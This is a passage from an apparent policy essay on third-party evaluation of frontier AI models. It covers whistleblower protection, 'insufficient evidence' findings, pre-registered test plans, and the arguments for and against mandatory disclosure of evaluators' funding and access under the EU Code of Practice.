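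The EU Code uses broader wording. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a developer not retaliating against "any person" who tells the authorities about systemic risks they learned of through work for the developer. "Any person" could include an evaluator's staff, but this is only an example and doesn't cover telling the press. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators as well as protection for whistleblowers.

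Legal protection may not be enough in such a small field. If three people knew about a deleted paragraph, the evaluator can probably guess who reported it, and few other employers need the same skills. An outside contact who accepts anonymous reports would help a little.

Published corrections are useful, but an evaluator that discovers its own mistake decides whether to publish one, and readers of an old system card may never see it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a developer to update its Model Report, with a dated log of the changes, if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. A serious correction by an outside evaluator could trigger that duty. The AI Office would then learn of the mistake, though the public might not.

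### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

An evaluator that doesn't get the access it needs may overstate what it learned because it is under pressure to give a clear answer. Kalkar and colleagues propose treating a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer can't influence the outcome by withholding information. The evaluator would state what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess.

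Suppose a developer gives an evaluator three days to decide whether a model can help with biological weapons, and refuses to provide the version without safeguards. The evaluator finds nothing alarming in its tests. If it could only report "pass" or "fail", it would probably report "pass". Under the proposal, it would report that it could not reach a conclusion because the developer refused to provide the version without safeguards.

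The proposal works only if an inconclusive result has consequences for the developer. If a failure delayed a release and "insufficient evidence" didn't, a developer that expected to fail would do better to withhold access to the model. A regulator could prevent this by treating the two results alike until the developer provided the missing access. It would also have to judge whether the evaluator's request was reasonable, because an evaluator could ask for far more than it needed. Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to an impartial arbitrator whose decision would be binding.

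They also want evaluators to record a plan before testing starts, listing the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed. Evaluators would have to document the reason for any later change. If the plan listed five tests and the report gave results for three, anyone with both documents would notice the omission. The plan might reveal private test questions, so the evaluator could deposit it with the oversight body and publish only the number and subjects of the tests.

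### For and against compulsory rules

Mandatory disclosure would stop evaluators from losing work to rivals that conceal similar fees. It would also give evaluators a reason to refuse contracts that require secrecy. If the law had required Epoch AI to name its sponsor, it would have been in a much better position to negotiate with OpenAI.

Requiring outside evaluation could also help new evaluators get started. The European think tank interface argued that the Code should require it by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no suitable evaluator. One reason was that this would give new organisations the certainty to enter the market. The final Code is close to that position. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement as a way to build trust that the results were objective.

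*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the draft's demands for evaluator access went far beyond "still-evolving norms", and that reporting every six months would divert safety staff to redundant paperwork. Another submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. The expertise condition misses part of the purpose of third-party evaluation, because readers want someone else to check a developer's work even when the developer has excellent experts.

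The cost to small evaluators is a more serious problem. If registration, accreditation and legal advice cost $60,000 a year, that would be 12% of the income of an evaluator that earns $500,000, but only 0.006% for a firm that earns $1 billion. Large consultancies are also more likely to have other business with developers, so expensive rules could drive out some of the most independent evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest scaling the requirements to the evaluator's size, so that a small organisation could provide written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations without employing a compliance team.

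Standards can also become outdated quickly. If a 2025 law had required evaluators to publish METR's time horizon for every new model, METR would have had to publish a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider robust. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what evaluators can already measure and add requirements as methods improve.

This objection is much weaker against disclosure rules. Test methods may change every few months, but readers will still need to know who paid, how long the evaluator had access to the model and whether the developer could block publication. Evaluators already have this information, so disclosing it takes little work. Legislators could require disclosure now from small and large evaluators alike, and leave test methods to a standards body, which can revise them more easily than legislators can amend a law.
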